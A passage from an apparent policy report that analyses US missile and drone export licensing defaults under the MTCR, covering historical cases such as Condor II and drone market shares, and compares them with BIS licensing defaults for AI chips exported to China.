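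Senator Bob Menendez raised a different objection, that the 2020 decision made the United States more likely to export deadly weapons to human rights abusers. Ford replied that every military sale would still go through review under the Conventional Arms Transfer Policy. Officials consider human rights in that review, but they weigh them against other interests and can approve a sale despite human rights concerns.

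### What if other suppliers do the same?

In 2020, Stohl raised a concern about imitation. Van Diepen later warned that other suppliers could copy the "national discretion" behind the January 2025 memorandum.

Vaddi and Craft answer that the countries that benefit are mostly close allies and many others now cooperate closely on export controls. Individual exports still need safeguards agreements. They also argue that access to American technology gives countries a reason to tighten their own controls, as Britain and Australia did under AUKUS, their defence technology pact with the United States. They point out that North Korea and Iran built large missile and drone forces outside the regime anyway, then supplied Russia.

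These are good reasons to expect the United States to export carefully, but they are little help in predicting how another supplier might use the precedent. Russia could still do harm by selling its own missiles more freely, even though it already buys Iranian drones.

The damage from copying would also depend on which policy a government copied. If Russia adopted the 800 km/h rule, it could sell slow drones more freely, but its missiles would stay under the presumption. If it copied the January 2025 memorandum, it could approve ballistic missiles for countries it trusted, a very different group from those Washington trusts. The fighter comparison has no published technical limit, so a supplier could apply it to almost any drone.

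### Should space launchers get separate treatment?

Van Diepen argues that the January 2025 memorandum undermines the MTCR's practice of treating space launchers and ballistic missiles alike. The United States may now help with a space launcher in a country outside the regime but refuse to help with a military missile there. It will then find it harder to persuade other governments to oppose launchers in Iran or North Korea.

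Vaddi and Craft reply that the old policy held back American companies without stopping foreign programmes. South Korea, a close ally, turned to Russia for launcher technology. India, Japan and Australia were already advancing their space programmes in 1987 and now have substantial launch capabilities. The United States also benefits from allied rockets and recently sent a Space Force payload into orbit on a Japanese one.

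This is a fair case for helping established allies, but it does not address Van Diepen's point about the technology. India is also an awkward example, because it moved technology from its civil space programme into missiles. The argument for helping Japan has to rest on trust in Japan, and other governments could justify helping Iran by saying that they trust Iran.

They also disagree about the commercial effects. Van Diepen expects American exports to strengthen foreign rivals and badly undercut the US missile, drone and launch industries over time. Vaddi and Craft think those rivals are growing anyway, and that American suppliers may miss out on business if the old restrictions stay.

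### Karako's presumption of approval for allies

Karako thinks all three changes were too small. By his account, the 2020 policy left the details to the State Department's non-proliferation offices, which added delays and conditions. The Biden memorandum went further in principle because it covered every kind of Category I system, but it kept the presumption of denial, and it was unclear whether officials had meaningfully carried it out. The September 2025 policy helped only drones.

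He wants the United States to replace the strong presumption of denial with a strong presumption of approval for close allies and partners, while keeping tough controls on rivals. The new presumption would apply to missiles as well as drones, and to assistance in building them. For example, he wants the United States to help Japan and Australia produce Tomahawk or hypersonic missiles, which could conflict with the ban on production facilities. He argues that allies with enough conventional missiles will feel less need for nuclear weapons. Vaddi and Craft make the same argument but want to stay within the Guidelines. Karako would leave the MTCR if it could not accommodate the change.

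The nuclear argument is plausible, especially for South Korea, but Karako offers little evidence that a shortage of American missiles would drive an ally to build a bomb. Doubts about whether the United States would defend that ally might matter more. His Ukraine example is weaker. He blames MTCR restrictions for Ukraine's use of Turkish Bayraktar drones instead of American ones when Russia invaded in 2022, but the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so a similar American drone would not have been in Category I.

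Karako's proposal does have the advantage of requiring the United States to be candid. A presumption of approval for allies would openly contradict the Guidelines, which make no exception for them, so the United States would have to either persuade the other partners to change the text or admit that it no longer followed it.

### The sales that followed

Kimball said Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might benefit from the 2020 policy, because the United States had refused both countries large drones. Neither country got the drones quickly. A deal to sell the UAE the MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper, stalled under the Biden administration. President Trump's tour of the region in May 2025 did not revive it, according to Breaking Defense.

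The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Qatar* (2025) announced on 26 March 2025 that the State Department had approved a possible sale of eight MQ-9Bs with bombs and other equipment, for an estimated $1.96 billion. The two governments signed an agreement in Doha that May. Qatar is outside the MTCR, so this was a marked change from the practice of selling such drones to MTCR partners. The approval came months before the fighter-style policy, so the United States did not need that policy to approve a large armed drone for a Gulf state.

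Saudi Arabia was the main customer expected to benefit from the September 2025 change. It had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s that spring, and Reuters reported that the new interpretation would unlock the sale. By November the talks had grown to cover up to 130 MQ-9Bs and up to 200 Gambits, combat drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia*.

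Saudi Arabia had not signed a contract for the MQ-9B by mid-2026, and Shephard's *Middle East UAV market underscored by $17bn in unsigned deals* listed the purchase as the region's largest drone programme still without one. The fighter sale moved faster. In September 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia, worth $24.3 billion according to Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Fighter-style review can evidently lead to approval of very advanced weapons for a country outside the MTCR. The drones may have been delayed more by price, configuration or production than by licensing.

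The lighter default has not led to approval for every country. When Reuters reported the September 2025 change, the United States was not selling or donating large drones to Ukraine because it feared that Russia might capture the technology, the kind of risk that officials should catch in case-by-case review.

Demand for the MQ-9B is strong. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* counted $12 billion in signed deals by July 2026. That figure does not measure the effect of the policy changes, because it does not separate sales that the old default would have blocked from sales to long-standing customers.

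### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to put a broader exemption into law through H.R. 3068, which ExecutiveGov calls the Missile Technology Control Revision Act. The bill would declare that the United States no longer applies a presumption of denial to MTCR exports to NATO members, major non-NATO allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) contained the same declaration, word for word. According to the sponsors' statement on Capitol Releases, the bill would also remove an MTCR requirement from the main US arms export law, so that countries with a defence trade exemption could get missile items faster.

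The bill describes the regime inaccurately. It would end the presumption of denial for "Category 1 or 2" items, but Category II items face that presumption only when a government judges that the buyer intends them for weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, the bill would end the presumption in that case too.

It also covers a broad group of about 50 countries, including major non-NATO allies. The president can grant that legal status, and Pakistan has it. The United States imposed sanctions in 1993 over Chinese missile exports to Pakistan, so alliance status is a poor guide to missile risk. The January 2025 memorandum's test of whether a country has strong export controls is a better guide.

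A House committee approved an amended version of the bill 26 to 24, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 3068 (119th) Bill Overview* shows that it is still at the committee stage. Karako notes that the executive branch could make the same changes without legislation.

Another bill would exempt more arms sales from congressional review. The Arms Control Association's *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* reports that the bill would raise a review threshold from $25 million to $105 million for NATO and Five Eyes countries, and from $14 million to $30 million for others. A sale as large as Qatar's would still be well above the new limits, but smaller sales of parts and subsystems might fall below them.

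### Have other governments followed?

No other MTCR partner appears to have publicly adopted the American speed threshold or the fighter comparison. This is weak evidence against the fear that partners would rapidly copy the United States, because they rarely explain their Category I decisions and could approve a sale without announcing a policy.

China, which is outside the regime, revised its drone controls in October 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* that Beijing had tightened controls on some higher-risk items and simplified exports of products in wide civilian use. The Chinese commerce ministry presented the changes as a response to technology and did not say it was following Washington.

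The relaxation has been uneven even within the American government. The Commerce Department eased its controls on smaller drones twice in 2026. In January, its Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let companies export commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance without a licence to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a separate export control regime. In August, it let them export many drones with less than three hours' endurance and a range of less than 300 km to most destinations without a licence. It also opened a licence exception for some longer-range drones going to close allies, but according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, the exception does not cover drones that can carry 500 kg to 300 km.

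## Have the two defaults slowed the spread of missiles and drones?

In the 25 years after the MTCR began, the number of countries developing long-range ballistic missiles fell, while cruise missiles and armed drones spread widely. The Guidelines set the same two defaults for all of these weapons, so the defaults alone cannot explain both results. Showing that the defaults worked would also require separate evidence that partners sold fewer Category I systems, that foreign missile programmes slowed or stopped, and that the difference between the defaults was the reason.

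### Sales of complete missiles

The Soviet Union dominated the trade in complete missiles in the 1970s and 1980s. China became a major concern in March 1988, when news emerged that it had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km. According to Bowen, Russia and China had both stopped exporting complete ballistic missiles in violation of the MTCR by January 1993, and only North Korea was still willing to do so. That date is slightly too early, because the reported delivery of Chinese M-11s to Pakistan came only two months before it, and at least 24 missiles went illegally from Russia to Armenia in 1996, a year after Russia became an MTCR partner.

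The drop in sales was still large, but neither Moscow nor Beijing belonged to the regime when it cut back. Moscow promised to follow the Guidelines in 1990. Beijing did so in 1992, partly because Washington lifted sanctions in return. The presumption of denial gave both a standard to commit to, but American bargaining was much of the reason they agreed to it.

Western companies mostly sold parts and know-how. In *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, a review of the regime's first 25 years, Karp describes Western European countries as the worst offenders in 1987, because they were willing to supply Iraq with larger rocket engines. Karp adds that the negotiators had given up on stopping the spread of Soviet Scuds before they announced the regime. About a dozen countries already had them, and the technology later reached more.

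### The Condor II programme

Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982 and then began work on a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. Condor II was a two-stage missile designed to carry 500 kg over 1,000 km, which put it well inside Category I. Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, at least $3 billion, according to NTI, a non-profit group that tracks weapons programmes. Egypt acted as a middleman, and Argentina did the development and testing. American intelligence agencies believed that Egypt and Iraq would each receive 200 missiles.

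The three countries relied on more than 150 West European engineers and about 20 companies. West Germany's MBB provided guidance systems, Italy's SNIA-BPD provided the rocket motors, France's Sagem provided the navigation equipment, and West Germany's MAN provided the mobile launchers. Consen, a Swiss-based group, managed the work. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*, the suppliers used Consen to conceal their role after 1985.

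France, Italy and West Germany were founders of the MTCR, but its announcement in April 1987 did not end the supply. An NTI chronology (2010) cites an internal Consen document from that June that still listed all four companies. In the autumn, American and British officials said that SNIA-BPD was supplying the project in violation of the regime. Early in 1988, Consen began sending technology through a second office in Monaco, where regulation was loose. Iraq had meanwhile started building its own Condor II factory.

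The partners concentrated on the project from September 1988. At their first plenary, in Rome, they named it a "project of concern" and agreed to prioritize blocking it. The next month, American officials stopped Iraq from buying mixers for solid rocket fuel. The Commerce Department did not yet control such mixers, so the officials probably acted on what they knew about the buyer.

Over the next few years the project fell apart, for several reasons at once.

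| Setback | Date | Role of export licensing |
|---|---|---|
| The US charges Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, with conspiring to export missile materials | 1988 | Indirect: a criminal case against people evading controls |
| The US blocks the mixers for Iraq | October 1988 | Direct |
| Engineers cannot get the guidance and control systems to work together | Late 1988 | Possible: Consen stopped giving technical help that year |
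| Iraq stops paying | 1989 | None |
| Italian police detain nine former SNIA technicians | July 1989 | Indirect: a criminal case over illicit arms trading |
| President Bush tells Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, that the country could lose US credits | September 1989 | None |
| The US agrees to sell Argentina computers, nuclear technology and guidance systems | February 1993 | Approval of exports as a reward |

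Menem told Bush in 1990 that the programme was over, and Argentina dismantled the plant in 1993. The missile had never flown.

Bowen gives most of the credit to the partners' embargo and American diplomacy. Robert Walpole, a US intelligence official who had followed the project closely, told senators in 1999 that the MTCR and American efforts had "worked extremely well". But the loss of Iraq's money might have been enough on its own to end the project. NTI cites an estimate that Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to continue alone, at a time when it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt and prices were rising by 40 per cent or more a month.

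The controls probably mattered most by delaying the work. If European engineers had been free to keep helping, Argentina might have had a working missile before Iraq withdrew, and a finished weapon would have been much easier to sell to another backer.

### Reviewing components one at a time

An official who reviews a single application sees only one part of a missile programme. In January 1989 the American company LTV was seeking a licence to export rocket technology to SNIA-BPD. The buyer was in a founding partner country and made the solid-fuel motors for Europe's Ariane satellite launcher, so an official who did not know about SNIA's work on Condor II would have had little reason to object. Senator Jeff Bingaman asked the State Department to refuse the licence because of that work.

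Many of the goods also looked harmless. According to FAS, an American research organisation, more than a dozen US companies were involved in Iraq's part of the project, and their equipment went into infrastructure such as buildings and utilities. Before December 1990, the Commerce Department could not legally block an export on missile grounds unless the item was in the Annex. Bowen explains that sales to Iraq exposed this gap and led to the American catch-all rule.

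A stricter default for components would not have solved these problems. Rocket motors and guidance sets were already in Category I, and the European founders had promised to presume denial for them. But a presumption of denial only affects sales for which someone seeks a licence. The companies kept supplying the project because they hid what they were doing and because Italy and West Germany, which were keen to promote exports, enforced the rules poorly.

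The Rome meeting helped because it gave officials a specific project to look for, Condor II. They could refuse any item, however ordinary, that might end up in it. In practice this worked like a presumption of denial for that project. Case-by-case review can therefore be strict when governments know which projects they are trying to stop, but in 1987 the partners had not yet agreed on which ones to stop.

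### Missile programmes before and after 1987

By Karp's count, roughly a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental ballistic missiles in the late 1980s. By 2012 he counted only Iran, North Korea and India, with Pakistan as a possible fourth. "Considering" is a loose standard, and some of the dozen might never have gone further.

Knox (2017), a University of Pennsylvania paper, compiled data on all the ballistic missiles that countries possessed in May 2017, traced how they had spread globally and by region, and concluded that the MTCR had slowed their spread. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, likewise judged that the spread of missiles for delivering weapons of mass destruction had been "suppressed to a remarkable degree". But an Arms Control Association article calls the regime's achievements on such missiles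 "minimal at best and dubious at worst".

Comparing the years before and after 1987 can't easily settle the question, because the Cold War ended soon afterwards, and Karp gives that a major role. With fewer wars between states, governments found large missile forces harder to justify and could cut them or turn to peaceful rockets.

Cost and outside pressure also explain some of the cases. South Africa ended its satellite launcher program partly because the launcher could not compete with existing rockets. American officials had been making this argument to its government. The United States had also imposed sanctions on South Africa's state arms company for receiving Israeli rocket technology. The United States also offered incentives, since Brazil and South Korea joined the MTCR on terms that let them continue their space rocket programs.

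Karp thinks countries such as Argentina and South Africa gave up long-range missiles because of a growing norm against them, not because they lacked the technical ability to sustain the programmes. That explanation is hard to accept in Argentina's case, because its missile still lacked a working guidance system.

The best evidence that export controls had an effect of their own is that they hurt countries that depended on foreign technology much more than those that didn't. Brazil depended on it, and Bowen reports that the partners' embargo almost halted work on its launcher, even though Brazil had obtained some guidance technology on the black market. India and Israel had started long before 1987, when Western technology was easier to buy, and they learned to make much of what the partners later withheld. The end of the Cold War does not explain this difference. However, this compares only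 three countries, and they differed in other ways, including the threats they faced.

It also fits Ozga's 1994 claim that the regime could slow the spread of technology but could not by itself prevent a country from developing missiles. Two years later, a panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, called the MTCR "a positive influence" but warned that a US intelligence estimate had relied on it too heavily.

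Cruise missiles are a useful comparison because the same Annex and defaults cover them. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, report that three countries had cruise missiles in 1987, compared with 23 countries and one armed group by 2021. The 1987 figure must leave out anti-ship missiles, since Argentina had French Exocets in 1982, but the increase is still striking. Cruise missiles share much of their technology with ordinary aircraft, and Karp points out that leading partners made them respectable by relying on them in war. A presumption of denial is much less useful when the technology is easy to find and the governments applying it see the weapon as normal.

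### Supply from North Korea and Iran

North Korea sold Scuds and the means to produce them to Iran and Syria in the early 1990s, and its longer-range Nodong missile to Iran and Pakistan. American sanctions made little difference because the country was already isolated and needed the money. Egypt, which had left the Condor project in 1989, received Scud technology and spare parts from North Korea in 1996. NTI cites a report that Israeli and American intelligence believed Egypt had also given North Korea what it learned from Condor.

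Missile sales by North Korea, which is outside the regime, later fell sharply. Karp describes an analysis by Joshua Pollack, who found that export controls had helped but that the main reason was a shortage of buyers.

Suppliers outside the regime were not fully independent of its members either. In 2010 North Korea displayed a missile apparently derived from a Soviet submarine-launched design, which made Karp doubt that Russia was keeping its commitments. Leaked American cables alleged that Chinese-made graphite vanes, a part used in rocket exhausts, were still reaching Iran through North Korea that year. The Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin argued that Iran could by then continue its missile program without imports, although imports would speed it up. If Rubin was right, refusing components could still slow Iran down.

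Iran has also become a major supplier of loitering munitions. According to the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, it has exported them to Russia, Tajikistan, and armed groups including Hezbollah and the Houthis. The best-known model, the Shahed-136, carries a warhead of roughly 50 kg, a tenth of the Category I payload threshold. Even an MTCR partner selling such a drone would normally start from case-by-case review.

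### Did the presumption give away the drone market?

Complaints about lost sales helped to justify the American changes since 2018. CSIS goes further, arguing that by refusing to export large drones, the United States encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own industries and opened the market to China, which sells with fewer conditions. If so, the presumption of denial made proliferation worse.

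| Period | Measure | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–10 | Estimated production cost of all exported drones, including loitering munitions | Israel 73% |
| 2011–20 | Same | China 43%, United States 28%, Israel 22% |
| 2011–19 | Countries that acquired armed drones | 11 of 18 bought from China, one from the United States |
| 2018 to September 2023 | Number of armed-drone sales by China, Turkey and the United States | Turkey 65%, China 26%, United States 8% |

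The first two rows come from *Rising Demands and Proliferating Supply* (Sanders, Holderness and colleagues, 2023), which is based on records from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade. The third is from *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann), and the last is from CNAS. The rows use different measures, so they do not form a single trend. CNAS dates the peak in Chinese sales to 2014, and by 2021 Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier.

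The argument is weakest for Israel. Israel already led the market in 2001–10, mainly with medium-sized surveillance drones, and it has generally chosen not to export armed ones apart from loitering munitions. American drones of a similar size would usually have been in Category II, so the presumption of denial did not keep them off the market.

The same is true of Turkey's success with the Bayraktar TB2, which is also too small for Category I. Turkey is an MTCR partner and works under the same Guidelines as the United States. CNAS attributes Turkey's rise partly to fast delivery and publicity from the TB2's use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Most of the armed drones the United States had to offer were larger and more expensive.

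China is a better example for the critics. Its Wing Loong 2 is similar to the American Reaper, a Category I drone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States turned down Jordan's requests for drones for years before Jordan bought Chinese ones. C4ISRNET's *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales* reports the same pattern for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These countries normally buy American weapons, and the Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) found that of the main buyers of China's armed drones, only Pakistan was a major customer for China's other arms. This is what one would expect if American refusals had sent buyers to China.

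But the presumption was only one of the reasons for those refusals. A separate 2015 US policy required officials to consider whether the buyer of any military drone would use force lawfully and avoid unlawful surveillance. Sanders and colleagues also point to China's lower prices and willingness to sell to governments with poor human rights records. Most buyers in the Middle East and Africa had no diplomatic relations with Israel, the other large supplier, so China faced little competition there.

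Fiala's *China's Drone Diplomacy* traces China's drone exports partly to a defence-industrial strategy that gave priority to unmanned systems. So Chinese companies would probably have sold drones abroad whatever the United States did, though perhaps fewer to American partners.

The statistical study *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) supports the view that Chinese supply mattered. It analysed which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Until 2010 a country's form of government made no significant difference. From 2011 non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them, which the study attributes to China's arrival as an exporter. This is good evidence that a new supplier can change who gets a weapon, but the study does not measure how many of those buyers would have bought American drones under a less restrictive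 default.

If the presumption of denial had been the main obstacle to American sales, they should have risen after the 2020 policy change moved slower drones to case-by-case review. CNAS, which blames the MTCR for the rise of Chinese and Turkish competitors, nevertheless found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones in the three years after the change. This is a rough test, because three years is a short time for large arms deals, and some buyers already had Chinese drones by 2020 and may not have needed more. The MQ-9B's more recent success also suggests that sales can pick up later. Still, the slow response suggests that price, human rights concerns and American caution had been limiting sales too.

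Critics sometimes make two arguments that are hard to combine. Horowitz (2017) wrote that the spread of drones was "inevitable" and that the MTCR was not substantially limiting it. CSIS argues that American restraint helped to create rival producers. If those producers would have emerged anyway, the presumption of denial lost American companies some sales but did little to increase the number of drones in the world. If restraint did create them, a looser policy could have slowed their growth, but by putting more American drones into the same countries.

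### How much can the defaults themselves explain?

A good test of the defaults would compare exports just above the Category I threshold with similar exports just below it. Drone makers' behaviour gives a partial answer. Sanders and colleagues mention an Israeli drone with a payload of 450 kg, and China has said that the drones it exports fall just below the Category I limits, according to Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. In 2018 the research organisation RAND counted ten countries with Category I drones and more than 15 with drones just under the line, C4ISRNET reported. Price is an unlikely reason to stop at 450 kg, although smaller drones are cheaper. Even suppliers outside the regime seem to have deliberately stayed below the threshold.

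For missiles, the clearest sign of an effect is France's decision, under American pressure, not to supply rocket engine technology to India and Brazil. Under case-by-case review, France could have approved the sales as peaceful. The presumption of denial gave American diplomats a rule to cite, but they still had to persuade France.

The presumption of denial therefore probably helped reduce transfers of complete rockets and major subsystems by governments that had accepted the Guidelines. It contributed much less to the end of particular missile programmes. Money, prosecutions and American pressure played a large part in those cases, and the most useful licensing decisions often concerned components that officials could have refused under either default. For drones, the presumption mostly changed which ones countries bought and from whom. A country that could not buy a Reaper could buy a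 Wing Loong 2, and the difference in payload hardly mattered for most of its intended missions.

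## Where do AI export rules already use different licensing defaults?

American export rules for AI chips use presumptions of approval, presumptions of denial and case-by-case review. BIS issues the licences under the same regulations that cover missile-related equipment such as rocket-propellant mixers. In the MTCR, the default depends mainly on the item, and the Guidelines treat partners and other countries alike. For AI chips, BIS also considers the destination country, the location of the buyer's headquarters and, in some cases, how many chips have already gone to that country.

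BIS has written three main rules that set licensing defaults for AI exports since January 2025. The AI Diffusion rule set a default for every country, but BIS never enforced it. A January 2026 rule relaxed the default for chips such as Nvidia's H200 going to China. In November 2026 BIS extended licensing to computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad.

### How BIS measures a chip

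BIS began restricting advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since that revision, it has measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

The H200 can carry out about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high, but those assume that the chip can skip the half of the numbers in a calculation that are zeros. BIS's definition of TPP excludes that shortcut.

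The strictest chip controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance for their size. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

BIS can add up TPP across chips, so it can use TPP to limit quantities as well as to classify products. A thousand H200s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. A buyer refused one fast chip may be able to do much the same work with several slower ones, although connecting them loses some speed. Missile payloads don't add up this way, since two missiles that each carry 250 kg cannot deliver a 500 kg warhead.

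### The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before it left office. Exporters of the most advanced chips had previously needed licences only for certain countries and buyers. The rule extended the requirement to the whole world and set different licensing defaults for friendly countries than for the rest. It also added a control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training.

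| Destination | Advanced chips | Closed model weights trained with 10²⁶ or more operations |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom | Presumption of approval | Approval |
| Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to a national cap | Presumption of denial |
| Arms-embargoed countries, such as China and Russia, and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

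The large middle group included India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. Each country could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 49,900 H200s. Orders of up to about 1,700 such chips per buyer per year did not count towards the cap. Operators of large data centres could also apply for validated end-user status, an advance approval with separate, larger allowances.

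The MTCR has no equivalent of this middle group. Under its Guidelines, Category I approvals are supposed to be "rare", but there is no numerical limit. The Diffusion rule set one, which was much easier to apply but meant that a company's chances of approval could depend on what other buyers in its country had already ordered.

BIS controlled model weights only for "closed" models, whose developers keep them private. The 10²⁶ threshold applies to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not to operations per second. It would take 25,000 H200s, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, about four months to perform that many operations.

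The cap limited how much computing power a middle-group country could build up, but a country that had used its whole cap could still have trained a model above the threshold in about two months if all its chips were in one place.

The default for weights was stricter than the default for chips. An Indian company could expect approval for a shipment of chips within the cap, but refusal for the weights of an advanced closed model. One good reason for the difference is that a buyer can copy weights, unlike chips, and pass the copies on.

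### What happened to the Diffusion rule

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, so companies never had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and American allies, and says the replacement was not fully worked out.

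The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. They didn't know, for example, whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still needed a licence to receive advanced chips. BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023, but the Diffusion rule had made it part of the new worldwide system.

BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that a licence was still required for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company itself was. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that BIS's promise not to enforce covered only the newer destination-based controls, and only in transactions that did not involve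 such companies.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the provisions it removed included several licence exceptions and the whole control-list entry for model weights. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and still applies US controls worldwide to foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

The United States no longer has a separate licensing default for closed model weights or a three-level system for chips. In practice, it never applied the default for model weights. The remaining defaults are aimed mainly at China and at countries through which chips might reach it.

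### January 2026: case-by-case review for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 and similar products to approved customers in China. The United States would receive a 25 per cent payment under the arrangement, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The MTCR's six factors for judging an export include no such payment. The government had already approved Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips for sale in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

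BIS put the policy into the regulations on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip can move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if its TPP is less than 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read and write data in its memory. It matters a great deal for running language models because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights as it produces text. The H200 has the same TPP as its predecessor, the H100, but faster memory, so a threshold based only on TPP would not distinguish them.

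| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Default for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review, with certifications |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review, with certifications |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

These TPP figures come from multiplying the makers' published speeds by 16. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is well above both limits. The MI325X is only 0.4 per cent below the TPP limit. AMD launched it long before BIS chose that limit, and BIS names it in the rule as an example of a chip that qualifies, so officials probably set the limit to include products they had already decided to allow. This resembles the 800 km/h threshold that the United States set for drones.

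Some members of Congress wanted a stricter rule for chips above the limits. In January a House committee approved a bill that would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026). The bill would also let Congress review AI chip exports as it does arms sales. A ban would remove the discretion that officials have under a presumption of denial.

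### What the applicant has to certify

A chip below the two limits does not get case-by-case review automatically. The exporter must also supply a set of certifications, with evidence for some of them:

- US customers will not wait longer for their chips because of the export, and chip factories will not divert capacity from them.
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product, measured by TPP, as US customers have received since it went on sale.
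- The chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.
- The buyer screens its customers and has physical security, and the exporter lists any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, it will not pass on model weights trained on the chips without disclosure or BIS's permission.
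- An independent laboratory will test each shipment in the United States before it leaves.

The volume limit is half of American sales. If US customers had received 600,000 H200s, for example, Nvidia could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. A chip sold only in China would have no allowance because it would have no US sales. This makes it harder to design a chip for export that falls just below a control threshold, as some drone makers seem to have done with their drones.

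The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. If BIS withdraws a laboratory's approval, exporters that use that laboratory lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

An application without the certifications reverts to a presumption of denial. But BIS accepts a commitment to submit them before export, so officials can begin case-by-case review before they have seen all the evidence.

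Under the chip rule, an exporter's promises help determine which licensing default applies. An MTCR exporter cannot get a more lenient default by making such promises, because a large drone is in Category I regardless of the buyer's security.

Several of the conditions protect American supply and have little to do with how the buyer will use the chips. BIS says it wants to keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The rule has no equivalent of the "material contribution" test for missile technology. Officials decide "on a case-by-case basis" from the information in the application, so two reviewers who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether China should have the chips.

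The relaxation also covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Re-exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's data centres outside China and Macau. A Chinese company could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s sent to Shanghai but face a presumption of denial for the same chips sent to its data centre in Malaysia.

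### How many more applications did BIS expect?

BIS estimated that the change would bring 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial. It gave the same reason in 2021 for slower drones.

The figure of 100 applications comes from the rule's paperwork section, and BIS does not explain how it reached that number. It is also a poor measure of how much computing power could be exported, because a single application can cover hundreds of thousands of chips.

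### The approvals that the House published

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the main US export control law to publish records of applications to sell AI chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000.

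The records cover the H200 and the MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that BIS approved 21 applications for a total of 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the 3,444,160 requested. These totals don't show how many applications BIS refused, because officials may have approved some for smaller amounts and left others undecided.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals for some of the buyers:

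| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

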